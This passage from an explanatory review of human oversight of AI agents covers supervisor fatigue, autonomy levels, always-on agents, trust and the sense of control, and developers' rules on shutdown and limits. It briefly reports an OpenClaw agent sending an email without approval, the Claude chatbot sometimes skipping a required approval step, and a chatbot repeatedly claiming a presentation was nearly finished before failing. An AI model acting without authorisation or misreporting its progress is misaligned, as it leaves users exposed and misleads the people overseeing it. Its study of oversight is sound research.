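Poor supervision could also affect future models, because companies use people's approvals and ratings to train them. A tired supervisor who approves anything fluent rewards the model for confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, and these make the next supervisor less likely to look closely. This can happen without anyone intending it whenever a company treats approval as a sign of careful review.

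The evidence for the argument is uneven. Decades of research support Bainbridge's concerns about skill, but much of the newer evidence comes from uses of AI other than supervising agents. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, which is weak evidence about whether someone can spot a bad database command. Mitchell and colleagues also rely on developers' own accounts of boredom and lost concentration. The fall in detection among Anthropic's testers fits the claim that attention fades within a session, but it doesn't show that skill declines over months. To test that, researchers would have to follow the same supervisors over time and compare them with people who kept doing the work by hand.

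The slogan is also wrong about what causes part of the problem. People lose skill because they stop doing the work, and they would lose it just as fast if they never checked the agent's output. Reading an agent's code carefully may even preserve some skill. Exposure is growing, since Anthropic reported in a later study that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool.

### Keeping supervisors capable

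Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining many remedies. To preserve their skills, supervisors would regularly do the underlying task without AI, much as Bainbridge wanted operators to run the plant by hand. This takes some of the time the agent was meant to save, so an employer has to decide which skills are worth keeping.

Other remedies protect the supervisor's attention. An agent could finish a set of related actions before showing the changes, so that the user can review them together. Software could check whatever needs no judgement. Organisations could enforce breaks, move people between supervised and unassisted work, and divide long or risky jobs among several supervisors. They could also stop rewarding staff for the volume of their output, and make sure that the person who checks an agent's work does not benefit from passing it.

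Mitchell and colleagues also want organisations to monitor the supervisors. A reviewer who spends no more time on complicated work than on simple work, or who no longer asks for more information when the stakes rise, may have stopped reviewing. These measures stop being useful once reviewers know about them, since a reviewer can leave a window open for two minutes without reading it.

Planted errors are harder to game, but Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the computer. An organisation can reduce this problem by planting few errors and telling the supervisor soon afterwards which ones were tests.

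Several of these measures, including breaks, rotations and later audits, work even when the supervisor's judgement has already slipped. Pop-up questions such as "what evidence would change your mind?" work only if the supervisor is still willing to think about the answer.

Mitchell and colleagues question whether people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns documents for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions and the person has to follow its plan as it unfolds. They add that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. These are reasons to expect a difficult adjustment, but people may still learn to supervise agents well.

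Mitchell and colleagues accept that better tools, such as clearer explanations and fuller logs, are necessary. Some critics expect these tools to solve the problem, but explanations can be wrong or increase misplaced trust, and no interface can make up for a reviewer's exhaustion or lack of subject knowledge.

Mitchell and colleagues dispute the expectation that human oversight will become unnecessary as developers get better at making models do what people want. They argue that nobody has demonstrated this, and that models trained on people's preferences pick up people's weakness for fluent, agreeable answers. They also argue that an agent serving people with conflicting needs will sometimes fail, however good it is.

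They assign software the checks that "do not require judgement", but Anthropic's automated check was better than its testers at judging dangerous commands. If software keeps improving at this, supervisors will need less skill at spotting obvious dangers, but they will still need to know what they want from the work and enough about the subject to recognise when they haven't got it.

### The case against full independence

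An agent could also run with no supervisor at all. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, which Mitchell wrote in 2025 with a partly different group, opposes going that far. It divides systems according to what the model controls:

| System | What the model does | What people still control |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Produces output that doesn't affect what the program does next | Everything |
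| Router | Chooses between paths that a developer wrote | How each path works |
| Tool call | Chooses a tool and the information to give it | What the tools do |
| Multi-step agent | Decides what to do next and whether to continue | Which tools exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | Writes and runs new code | Nothing |

Mitchell and her co-authors collected descriptions of agents from research, product marketing, surveys and news reports, then considered how each level of autonomy affected values such as accuracy, consistency and safety. Risks to accuracy, for example, build up over several steps. A language model that is wrong about a fact may select the wrong tool, and in a multi-step agent, later steps build on that mistake. If the agent has no limits, the outcome could be entirely different from what anyone wanted. If an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and nothing corrects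 its errors, it has only about a 60 per cent chance of getting 50 steps in a row right.

They also see benefits in greater autonomy. A more independent agent needs less guidance and can help with more things, such as navigating for a blind user. But they judge that at the highest level of autonomy, the risk of losing control outweighs these benefits. They reasoned about possible harms and did not measure how often agents at each level cause them.

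The argument rules out different agents depending on how "fully autonomous" is defined. The text describes a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run code "beyond predefined constraints". The table mentions no constraints, and its sample program creates code from a user's request and runs it. An ordinary coding agent is therefore fully autonomous under the table's definition, but not under the text's if it works inside a restricted area and cannot change the restrictions. The text's definition is more useful because it distinguishes working unsupervised from being impossible to stop.

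One reply to the argument is that some agents work in closed environments. An agent that runs a simulation can make many mistakes without affecting anyone, and Feng and colleagues, who have doubts about unsupervised agents, make an exception for such settings. The exception no longer applies once the agent can read websites or send messages, because an outsider can then try to hijack it and its mistakes can affect other people.

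Human involvement can also lower the quality of the work. Students in Kaber and Endsley's experiment did worse when they shared decisions about strategy with a computer, people in the experiment by He and colleagues spoiled some good plans, and Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI did worse than the AI alone at tasks where the AI was better. These findings are a good reason to keep people from adjusting every step, but not to keep them from stopping the agent, since stopping it doesn't require them to improve its work. The findings also come mostly from tasks with a correct answer, whereas users remain the best judges of what they want.

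A user watching the screen is only one safeguard, and often a weak one. A sandbox can prevent an agent from reaching files outside its project, whether or not anyone is paying attention. It also acts fast enough to stop the sudden failures that worried Bainbridge. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure it for each new capability. Letting an agent do more usually requires loosening the sandbox's restrictions, so the protection tends to weaken as the agent becomes more useful.

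These replies defend agents that work unattended within limits set by people. Such agents are semi-autonomous by the definition in the paper's text, and Mitchell and her co-authors prefer agents of that kind. The remaining disagreement is about whether limits set in advance give people enough control. They do if the agent cannot change them and someone foresaw the relevant danger. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi point out that testing before deployment cannot establish whether the relevant danger was foreseen, because developers build agents to handle situations that nobody listed.

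### Always-on agents

Some agents now routinely work unattended. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI introduced dots, always-on agents that OpenAI's *Introducing dots* describes as "built to handle everything". *Vibe Check* (Shipper, 2026) compares them to OpenClaw, Grok Bots and Muse, which also keep working over time. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reported that OpenAI extended dots from its more expensive plans to ChatGPT Plus on 2 December.

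Each dot has its own computer and can use the apps its user connects. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, a dot can "keep making progress between conversations" once its user gives it a goal. It might gather data for a presentation, look into what has changed, and update the slides as new information arrives. The user chooses what the dot may do on its own, reviews its work, and can redirect or pause it at any time.

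OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) lists safeguards that do not depend on the user watching. Each dot has a protected workspace, users can set custom rules for what it may do, and a separate check runs before it acts. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* that dots also ask for approval before sensitive actions. Ortiz reports that users must approve purchases made through ChatGPT's Wallet feature.

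Dots are always on but not fully independent. The user is an observer while a dot does research overnight, a consultant when giving feedback on a draft, and an approver when a dot needs permission to buy something. But users have far less chance to interrupt a dot than to interrupt Claude Code. The median Claude Code turn lasted 45 seconds, so a user could wait for it to end. A dot may work for hours while its user is asleep, and a user who doesn't know that something is wrong has no reason to pause it.

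Users have to do most of the supervision before and after the work. Beforehand, they decide which apps to connect and which actions need approval. Afterwards, they have to review both the work they asked for and anything else the dot chose to do, since OpenAI says that dots "keep looking for ways to help". Someone whose dot updates a sales presentation every week could trace a few figures to their source each time, which would test the dot's work and help them stay familiar with the numbers they have to present.

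## Trust and the sense of control

Someone whose agent works overnight cannot supervise each step, so they have to decide how far to trust it. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent, either a person or a machine, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. In their account, trust replaces supervision when direct observation becomes impractical. People's willingness to delegate also depends on how much control they feel they have, which can differ considerably from how much they actually have.

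### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, while reliance is a behaviour. Lee and See argue that people's beliefs about a system shape their trust, and trust shapes what they intend to do, but circumstances affect whether they do it. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, or may find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Conversely, someone with a deadline in ten minutes may send an agent's draft without trusting it. The growth of auto-approve among experienced Claude Code users is therefore direct evidence of greater reliance, but only indirect evidence of greater trust.

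In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley defined misuse as relying on automation too much and disuse as neglecting or underusing it. Lee and See give examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Parasuraman and Riley also use "abuse" for cases where designers and managers automate a function without considering how this will affect the people who work with it. They warn that abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse.

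False alarms are a common cause of disuse, often because designers do not allow for how rare the danger is. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, one of which is dangerous. A warning system flags that action, but also 2 per cent of the harmless ones. The user sees about 21 warnings, 20 of them false, and soon has good reason to ignore them, even though the system is right about 98 per cent of harmless actions.

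### Calibrated trust

Calibrated trust matches what a system can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's abilities and can lead to misuse, while distrust falls short of them and can lead to disuse. Lee and See add that trust should be specific to each of a system's functions and should change when circumstances affect how well it works.

Suppose an assistant finds free slots in a calendar almost perfectly but often gets time zones wrong. A user who trusts it moderately for everything may be right about its average quality, but will waste time checking the free slots and miss some of the time-zone errors. A user who decides how much to trust it for each task leaves it to find slots and checks only the meetings with people in other time zones.

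People can trust automation readily without being careless. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4 per cent of its failures when its reliability was constant, compared with 18.7 per cent for those who scored low. This may be because more trusting people are better at adjusting their trust to how well a system works.

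Three kinds of information help people decide how much to trust a system:

| Basis of trust | What it concerns | Example for a shopping agent |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | What the system does, and how reliably | It has ordered the right item 30 times in a row |
| Process | How it works, and whether its methods suit the situation | It compares prices including delivery |
| Purpose | Why its designers built it, and whether that fits the user's goals | It looks for the best deal for the user, not the highest commission |

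A single failure can undermine trust that rests only on performance. Research on human relationships suggests that trust lasts better when it also rests on an understanding of the other person's motives. A good record can also mislead. The shopping agent might order the right item every time and still choose the seller that pays its developer most. The user would need to know the agent's purpose to see the problem.

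### Delegation regret

Pochampally and colleagues examined how people's trust in a single agent varied between tasks. The agent, OpenClaw, can read and write files, run commands and send messages. The 20 participants were computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech who had all used ChatGPT but had never used OpenClaw. After each of five tasks, they rated the agent from 1 to 5 on several measures, including how successful it had been, how much they trusted it and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

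| Task | Success | Trust | Wish for approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which assignment file to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

Students wanted the agent to ask for approval significantly more for the email than for any other task, and they trusted it significantly less with the email than with any other task except the schedule. Most thought the email was adequate or good, but all 20 objected that the agent had sent it without asking, and 18 wanted a preview. One student had told the agent to send the message once it was written, but still thought it should have stopped for a person to review it.

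Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret". The user accepts that the agent did the work competently but regrets that it acted without their authorisation. Neither a better-written email nor a clearer explanation afterwards would solve the problem, because the students already understood what the agent had done. Smaller actions could cause the same discomfort. Eight students were surprised that the agent had saved the schedule as a file, and one complained that it "failed to mention" this.

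Trust varied much less across tasks than the wish for approval did. For the email, average trust was 0.70 to 0.85 points lower than for the other tasks, while the wish for approval was 1.80 to 2.25 points higher. Lee and See's definition helps explain this difference because it ties trust to vulnerability. A student could think the agent is about as competent at writing as at planning, but still want to check the email because a professor would see any mistake.

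The study cannot show which feature of the email mattered most, because the email was irreversible once sent, involved another person and was written in the student's name. The email task also had the lowest success rating, so weaker output may explain part of the fall in trust. The submission check had nominally higher stakes, but the agent only identified a file and left the student to submit it. High stakes alone were not enough to make students want to approve the agent's actions.

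The students all studied computer science at one university and did the tasks in the same order. They used a version of OpenClaw that sent email without a preview, but the email went to a test account, and Pochampally and colleagues expect people to object more strongly when the recipient is real. Eighteen students thought the agent riskier than an ordinary chatbot and 14 thought it more capable, but none ruled out using it.

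### A small amount of control

People may accept an imperfect system more readily if they can change its output. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested this with forecasts. The paper uses "algorithm aversion" to mean people's reluctance to use an algorithm they know to be imperfect, even when it does better than a person. Earlier research by the same team had found that most people chose an algorithm when they knew nothing about its performance, but often turned to human forecasts after seeing it make mistakes. This may partly reconcile their findings with *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), which found that people prefer algorithmic to human judgement.

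In the first of three experiments, 288 people predicted how well high-school students had done on a maths test, with a bonus for accuracy. They could use a statistical model whose predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. The share who chose to use it was 32 per cent when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, and 76 per cent when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

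The second experiment, with 816 people, varied the size of the permitted adjustment:

| Largest adjustment allowed | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| 2 percentiles | 68% |
| 5 percentiles | 71% |
| 10 percentiles | 71% |

The differences between the three adjustable versions could be due to chance. Yet an adjustment of 2 percentiles could reduce an average error of 17.5 only to 15.5, even if someone moved every forecast the full distance in the right direction. People seemed to want some control but not to care much about the amount.

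This token control still improved their forecasts, because more of them used the model instead of their own, less accurate judgement. In the third experiment, however, people who could change the model's forecasts freely were less accurate in the first round than people who had to accept them. They were also no more satisfied than people who could change the forecasts by at most 10 percentiles, though both groups were more satisfied than people who could change nothing.

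Adjusting the model also seemed to improve people's opinion of it. In the second round, 30 per cent of those who had been able to adjust it chose to use it unchanged, compared with 12 per cent of those who had not. However, those who had not been able to adjust it had made no forecasts of their own, so they had not seen how inaccurate their own forecasting was.

People are more willing to use forecasts they can adjust, whether the forecasts come from an algorithm or another person. In a further experiment, letting people adjust another person's forecasts by 5 percentiles raised the share who used them from 21 to 41 per cent, about as large a rise as for the model's forecasts.

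Designers can persuade people to use a good system by letting them adjust its output slightly, but this might also make people comfortable with a bad one. Dietvorst and colleagues add that larger adjustments may improve accuracy when people have important information the algorithm lacks. Users of AI agents often have such information, because they know what they want.

### Measuring the sense of agency

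The sense of agency is the feeling that one's own action caused an outcome. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026) separates an immediate feeling of agency from a judgement people make afterwards. Researchers measure the judgement by asking people how much they felt in control or how much they caused the outcome.

Researchers usually measure the sense of control through intentional binding, the tendency to perceive a voluntary action and its clear effect as closer together in time than they were. For example, a tone might sound 1,500 milliseconds after someone presses a button. If they estimate the gap at 1,300 milliseconds when they press it deliberately, but at 1,550 when a machine moves their finger, the difference of 250 milliseconds is a sign of agency.

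Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, used both measures in a flight simulator. Thirteen people from a French aerospace laboratory, none with particular flying expertise, had to steer around other aircraft. At the lowest of four levels of automation, they chose a new heading, set it with a scroll wheel and pressed a button to carry it out. At each higher level, the computer took over another of these steps, until the person only watched.

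With each step the computer took over, people perceived a longer gap between the command and its result, and rated themselves as having caused the manoeuvre less strongly. At the third level, the computer chose and set the heading and the person only pressed the button, much as a user approves an agent's proposed action. People felt less agency at this level than when they had chosen the heading themselves, although they pressed the same button. Users who approve an agent's actions through a prompt may therefore be in charge of those actions but not feel that the actions are their own.

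The experiment was small, and the final step, to full automation, is harder to interpret because there was no button press and people timed the gap from a light and a sound instead. The level of automation made no significant difference to their estimates at the shortest delay, 750 milliseconds.

Partial automation can increase people's sense of agency. In *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* (Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada, 2021), 60 people used a joystick to keep a cursor on a moving target. They were not told that a computer was correcting some of their error. Their sense of control rose as the computer corrected more of the error, up to 90 per cent, and then declined. With full automation, it was lower than with no help. Their ratings of their own performance kept rising even after their sense of control began to decline.

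The autopilot in one experiment visibly took decisions away from people, while the joystick system in the other let them keep making the movements and made the results look better. The joystick users apparently mistook the computer's help for their own skill. But the help may not need to be hidden, since Ueda and colleagues cite a study in which computer assistance increased people's sense of agency even when they knew about it.

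### Giving instructions

People usually control an AI agent by telling it what to do, which is less direct than moving a joystick. Didion and colleagues tested how this kind of control affects the sense of agency. In their first experiment, a participant pressed a key, a computer responded with a spoken command, and an outcome followed. Participants gave either a general instruction, using one key for everything, or a specific one, choosing among four arrow keys. A second experiment used a game to make the outcome more meaningful.

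Didion and colleagues found that participants had a sense of agency over the computer's first response but no immediate sense of agency over the final outcome. But when participants reflected on the outcome, they judged that they had caused it if it was meaningful and their instruction was specific. By this reasoning, someone who tells an agent to book the 10.05 train to Leeds is more likely to think that they caused the booking than someone who tells it to sort out their travel. Didion and colleagues recommend that designers encourage people to reflect on their part in what a system does, because their immediate feelings will not make them take responsibility.

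A small experiment with email assistants suggests that how people instruct an assistant affects their sense of control. In *Understanding and Supporting Formal Email Exchange by Answering AI-Generated Questions* (2025), people replied to emails without AI, by writing prompts, or by answering questions from the AI. Answering questions gave them a weaker sense of agency and control than either alternative. An agent that asks many questions may learn more about what its user wants but leave the user feeling that the agent controls the conversation.

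*What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, a review of research on people and artificial agents, describes an experiment in which people's sense of agency grew with the number of actions they could choose from.

There is some doubt about what intentional binding measures. *Forced Yet Free* (Toida, 2026) reviews studies in which people perceived a similar shortening of time between mechanically linked events, or after involuntary movements. In another study, having a choice of action changed people's ratings of their agency but not the binding. The measure also works over seconds, while an agent may take hours to finish a task. For long tasks, researchers will probably have to rely mostly on what people say.

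People's reports of how much control they had are also limited as evidence. Toida discusses "forcing", in which a magician steers a spectator towards a particular card while the spectator feels that the choice was free. The spectator is right that they picked the card, but does not know why they picked that one. Someone who chooses from an assistant's short list may likewise feel that the decision was entirely their own, even though the assistant ruled out most of the alternatives.

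### Asking only about risky messages

Few experiments have varied an AI agent's autonomy while measuring trust, sense of control and performance together. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports one such experiment with 450 people. Each participant provided real personal information, and an agent then spoke for them in a simulated group chat with colleagues or relatives. The information included some details that participants did not want the others in the chat to know.

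Zhang and colleagues compared three versions of an agent that sent messages. The first needed the user's approval for every message. The second sent messages by itself but stopped for approval when a separate model detected sensitive information. The third sent everything without giving the user a chance to intervene. The researchers also varied how much of the personal information the agent could use.

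People who approved only the risky messages felt more in control, trusted the agent more and worried less about privacy than people who approved every message. The selective prompts mainly reduced the loss of trust that came from giving the agent access to sensitive information. Trust, privacy concern and willingness to use the agent did not differ significantly between people who approved every message and people who could not intervene at all. Zhang and colleagues suggest that having to approve everything tires people and makes them feel responsible without supporting them.

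The evidence that selective prompts improved people's actual oversight is much weaker. Among people whose agent could use all their information, 68 per cent of those with selective prompts recognised that it had included something sensitive, compared with 62 per cent of those who approved everything and 58 per cent of those who could not intervene. With about 50 people in each group, the largest of these differences is about five people, so they could easily be due to chance.

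The detector also missed about one in six messages that disclosed something sensitive. A user who sees only the flagged messages may reasonably assume that the rest are safe, and so trust the agent too much. But people who had experienced a missed warning reported less trust, which suggests that some noticed. In Yan's experiment with an agent's daily actions, users who reviewed fewer actions were no better at blocking the ones that went beyond the task. The evidence that selective prompts make people feel in control is therefore stronger than the evidence that they help people catch mistakes.

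### Feeling more capable

People may also judge an AI system by what it does for their lives as a whole. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, July 2026) reports on 51 people in the United States, Germany and Singapore who used chatbots every day. The researchers, several of them from Google, collected video diaries and interviewed people in their homes and offices in 2025. They define "perceived agency" as a general sense of being able to shape one's life, which is broader than the feeling of having caused a particular outcome.

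Most participants thought that using AI had increased their agency, in one or more of five ways:

| Kind of agency | What people felt better able to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental | Complete tasks | Identifying a door part from a photograph |
| Cognitive | Organise thoughts and form opinions | Structuring ideas about philosophy |
| Affective | Understand and manage emotions | Thinking clearly when angry |
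| Relational | Deal with other people | Preparing for an interview |
| Structural | Find their way through institutions | Learning what to ask clinicians about a son's autism |

These gains often mattered more to people than the AI's mistakes. A business owner asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her the work was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using it because she felt it had helped her in more important ways, including leaving a religious cult. A medical student who had received a false figure in investment advice said the mistake couldn't break their trust in the AI because they had never trusted it.

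Beacock and colleagues conclude that established theories of trust may no longer explain how people use conversational AI. Their evidence counts against the idea that people use a system only if it is reliable. It is less of a problem for Lee and See, who hold that trust guides reliance without fully determining it. A person can sensibly use an unreliable chatbot if its mistakes do little harm and are easy to spot. Rhonda also seems to have trusted the chatbot in Lee and See's sense, since she believed it would help her achieve her goals, even though she could not count on it for a presentation.

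The gains varied with people's circumstances. Those with unstable lives and little support tended to use AI for more personal matters and to report the largest gains. Some people who were already confident and secure reported no gain. Those who doubted their own abilities were more likely to defer to AI. One woman repeatedly revised her work emails with ChatGPT, then blamed herself for wasting time.

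The study cannot show that AI caused these changes, and some of the gains may be illusory. It recruited daily users, so it would have missed people who gave up on chatbots because they found them useless. The participants also mostly used chatbots, which left them to act on the answers. People who practise for an interview with a chatbot still do the interview themselves, and they may take more pride in getting a better job than people whose agent submits their applications.

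### When control raises trust

More control seems most likely to raise users' trust when it lets them stop an action that could harm them. The students wanted to see an email before the agent sent it, and Zhang's participants trusted the agent that stopped at sensitive messages. Adding approval for every harmless message did not raise trust. Real control does not always reassure people. In the experiment by He and colleagues, people who could edit an agent's plan had less confidence in it.

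When users can barely change the result, for example by adjusting it up to 2 percentiles, control only makes them more comfortable. That comfort can still be useful if it leads people to use a system that deserves their trust. Satisfaction ratings would not show whether a design lets users affect the result or only makes them comfortable, but a test with deliberately planted errors could.

Delegation seems most likely to leave people feeling capable when they set a specific goal, care about the outcome and can do something worthwhile with the time they save. One participant in Beacock's study enjoyed two-hour lunches with her colleagues in the time AI saved her at work. This pattern fits self-determination theory, which holds that people can rely on others and still act autonomously if they endorse the arrangement.

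The same person can feel more capable while losing a skill. Another participant, Travis, was relieved that AI helped him analyse data, but worried that he was "getting dumb" when he wanted to ask a chatbot for a simple sum. He made himself do the sum in his head.

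## Who sets the level of autonomy and who answers for the result

Several parties usually have a say in how much an agent does alone. Suppose an employee uses an AI agent to book business trips. The company that developed the underlying model trained it to be careful about spending money. The company that built the booking product lets it buy train tickets without asking, but not flights. The employer caps spending at £300 a trip, and the employee has told the agent never to book anything before eight in the morning. If a strike then cancels the cheap train, the agent also helps set its own autonomy by stopping to ask whether a more expensive one will do.

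### From the developer to the agent

Each party mostly chooses from the options the previous one leaves open. OpenAI sets boundaries for its models, businesses that build on them direct their own applications within those boundaries, and users direct the work within the limits set by both, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Anthropic has a similar order, with itself first, then operators (its term for businesses that build on its models), then users.

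The company that builds the product also chooses the defaults, and many people never change them. When automated review became the default in Claude Code, new users got that arrangement without choosing it.

An employer can decide which agents its staff may use and how closely someone must supervise those agents. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* is one method for this. The employer scores an agent as low, medium or high on twelve dimensions, such as how sensitive its data is, how many people an error would affect and whether anyone could undo its actions. The employer also picks one of the five user roles from Feng and colleagues' scale. A single high score or the observer role puts the agent in the top risk tier, whatever the other scores. This prevents low scores from offsetting a serious danger, but it also puts even a harmless simulation in the top tier if it runs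 unattended.

A supplier can limit the employer's choice by contract. Microsoft's terms for its AI services forbid customers' applications from making decisions without appropriate human oversight if the decisions could seriously affect someone's legal or financial position.

An agent affects its own autonomy when it decides whether to stop. Safin and Balta distinguish checkpoints from escalation. A checkpoint is a pause at a fixed step. In escalation, the agent pauses because it judges that it shouldn't continue alone, perhaps because two documents contradict each other. Checkpoints are easy to audit but interrupt people even when nothing is wrong. Escalation avoids those interruptions but fails when the agent doesn't recognise that it needs help. Safin and Balta recommend checkpoints where the need for review is known in advance and escalation where it isn't.

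### Adaptable and adaptive automation

Human-factors researchers have long argued about who should change the level of automation while work is under way. In adaptable automation the user changes it, and in adaptive automation the system does. An adaptive system might take over some tasks when the user's error rate rises, when a particular event occurs, or when a measure such as heart rate suggests that the user is overloaded.

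Adaptive automation can help someone who is too busy to ask for help. But it also reassigns tasks without the user deciding, so the user has to notice the change and adjust. For this reason, in *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation* (2007), Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman preferred adaptable automation, in which the user decides. They wanted people to be able to delegate to machines as flexibly as they delegate to other people.

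Miller and Parasuraman based their design on a sports team's playbook. A captain can call a play with one word because the players have all learned it, and can add an instruction when needed. In the software version, the person and the computer share a description of each task, divided into subtasks and smaller steps. The person can order a whole task, specify some of the steps, or rule out certain methods, and the computer plans the rest. Their prototype planned missions for uncrewed aircraft.

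An office assistant could work the same way. "Prepare the monthly report" might be a play that covers collecting figures, drawing charts, writing a summary and circulating the result. One month the user calls the play without comment. The next month, after a mistake in the accounts, they add that the figures must come from the finance system and that they will circulate the report themselves. Miller and Parasuraman treated a level of automation as a pattern of roles and permissions across tasks. This fits the way pilots combine their automatic systems better than a single number does.

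This flexibility takes effort because the user has to decide what to delegate, possibly when they are busiest. Miller and Parasuraman describe a trade-off in which leaving more decisions to automation reduces the user's workload but makes the automation less predictable to the user.

Some experiments support the playbook. In RoboFlag, a simulated game of capture the flag, Parasuraman, Miller and colleagues found that people supervising a team of robots did better when they could both call plays and steer robots by hand than when they could do only one. This is evidence that flexible control works better than fixed control, but it doesn't show whether the user or the system should adjust the level of control.

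In *A comparison of adaptive and adaptable automation under different levels of environmental stress*, Sauer, Kao and Wastell (2012) trained 36 people to run a simulated industrial process, then tested them for four hours, partly in loud noise. Some chose the level of automation themselves, while for others the system changed it in response to events or to their performance. No arrangement clearly produced better performance. People who chose for themselves managed the system more actively and felt more confident, while those whose level depended on their performance reported more workload, fatigue and anxiety. With 12 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest difference in performance, so the case for letting users choose rests mainly on how they work and feel.

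It also matters whether an AI agent is reducing its own autonomy or increasing it. An agent that asks unnecessarily wastes a little of the user's time, while one that wrongly stops asking makes decisions the user meant to keep. It therefore seems reasonable to let an agent reduce its own autonomy freely but require the user's agreement before it takes more. Claude Code's auto mode already reduces its own autonomy by going back to asking the user after repeated blocks.

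### What developers tell their models

AI companies publish documents on how they want their models to behave, including how agents should use their autonomy. Anthropic published the current constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and uses it in training. OpenAI released a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models taking more consequential actions need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Microsoft has a 37-page draft, the *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, which Revell (2026) describes in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that Microsoft has not yet used the draft in training and plans to use a revised version to guide its models from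 2027.

The companies agree most closely on shutdown. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith) asks Claude not to undermine people with the proper authority to check it, for instance when they tell it to stop. This applies even when Claude is confident that it is right, because flawed training could have given it mistaken values without its knowing. Claude may still object openly, and it does not have to obey every user. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that OpenAI's models must support correction and shutdown, and report any sign that someone has compromised the oversight. THE Journal reports that Microsoft's draft requires models to accept shutdown and ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing the task.

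All three companies also want a model to keep within its limits even when this makes the task harder. Claude should stay within what people have asked and authorised it to do. Microsoft's models should fail a task rather than work around a rule. OpenAI's models may not get around a prohibition by delegation or other indirect means, so an agent that may not email clients may not ask another agent to email them.

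Anthropic and OpenAI differ more on when an assistant should stop to ask. Because waiting for an answer can waste a lot of time, Anthropic wants Claude to look for ways to keep working, such as making reversible choices, and to pause mainly before potentially destructive actions. OpenAI's models should also check with the user when they expect that the user might not endorse a request on reflection. This could cover many actions that destroy nothing, such as sending an angry email.

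The October version of the Model Spec also gives users more say over an agent's side effects, meaning changes it makes beyond the task. The principle that a model should control and report side effects has moved from the root level, which users cannot override, to the user level, where they can explicitly set it aside. Mowshowitz regrets the change, although an AI model he consulted thought it made no practical difference because users could already permit the same things.

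These documents describe what companies intend, but a model may behave differently, as Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge about Claude. When Michael and Roesner marked a tool in the Claude chatbot as needing approval, the chatbot sometimes acted without asking.

### A user who insists on a risky choice

Suppose a man with a secure job tells his agent to email his resignation and move his savings into a restaurant he plans to open. The agent warns him that he could lose most of the money. He says he knows this and wants to go ahead. The plan is legal, he has no dependants, and the agent can send the email and make the transfer.

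Anthropic wants Claude to weigh a person's welfare against their autonomy, and generally favour autonomy, when they want help with a legal activity that is dangerous only to them. Askell and Carlsmith also want Claude to treat people as intelligent adults who can decide what is good for them. Claude should therefore voice its concern about the resignation and then help. It could reasonably confirm the wording and date before sending it, since the user may be unable to take it back.

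OpenAI's model should do much the same. It may point out consequences he has overlooked and help him think, but it should not treat its prediction of what he will want as "a decision the user has already made". If the model predicts that he will regret the email by Friday, it may say so, but it may not hold the email back until then without telling him.

Under the priorities that THE Journal reports from Microsoft's draft, the man could halt the transfer at any point, and the agent could not look for a way around his bank if the bank blocked the payment. The priorities are less useful for deciding how hard the agent should argue with him, because he remains in control either way.

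The answer is less clear if half the savings belong to his wife, since she is then also at risk, or if his messages suggest he is unwell. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases.

Even an open warning can change what people do. In Yang's experiment with the investment letter, people were less likely to send the letter they had asked for when the assistant openly reopened their decision. An agent that asks the man a third time whether he is sure pressures him, even though the decision is still formally his.

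### Workers who answer for decisions they did not make

The man with the restaurant bears the consequences of his own decision. At work, one person may choose the system, another may use it, and a third may have to live with the result. Lee and colleagues interviewed 16 people in the United States about AI systems they used in their jobs, for about an hour and a half each. Six were doctors, five worked in banks, and five had jobs in which AI allocated work or recommended what to do, including two crew members at a chain and a director of recruitment. The interviews revealed three roles for the AI:

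| Role of the AI | Who makes the decision | What the worker answers for | What the worker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant (healthcare) | The worker | Their own decision | Signs of when the AI may be unreliable, suited to their expertise |
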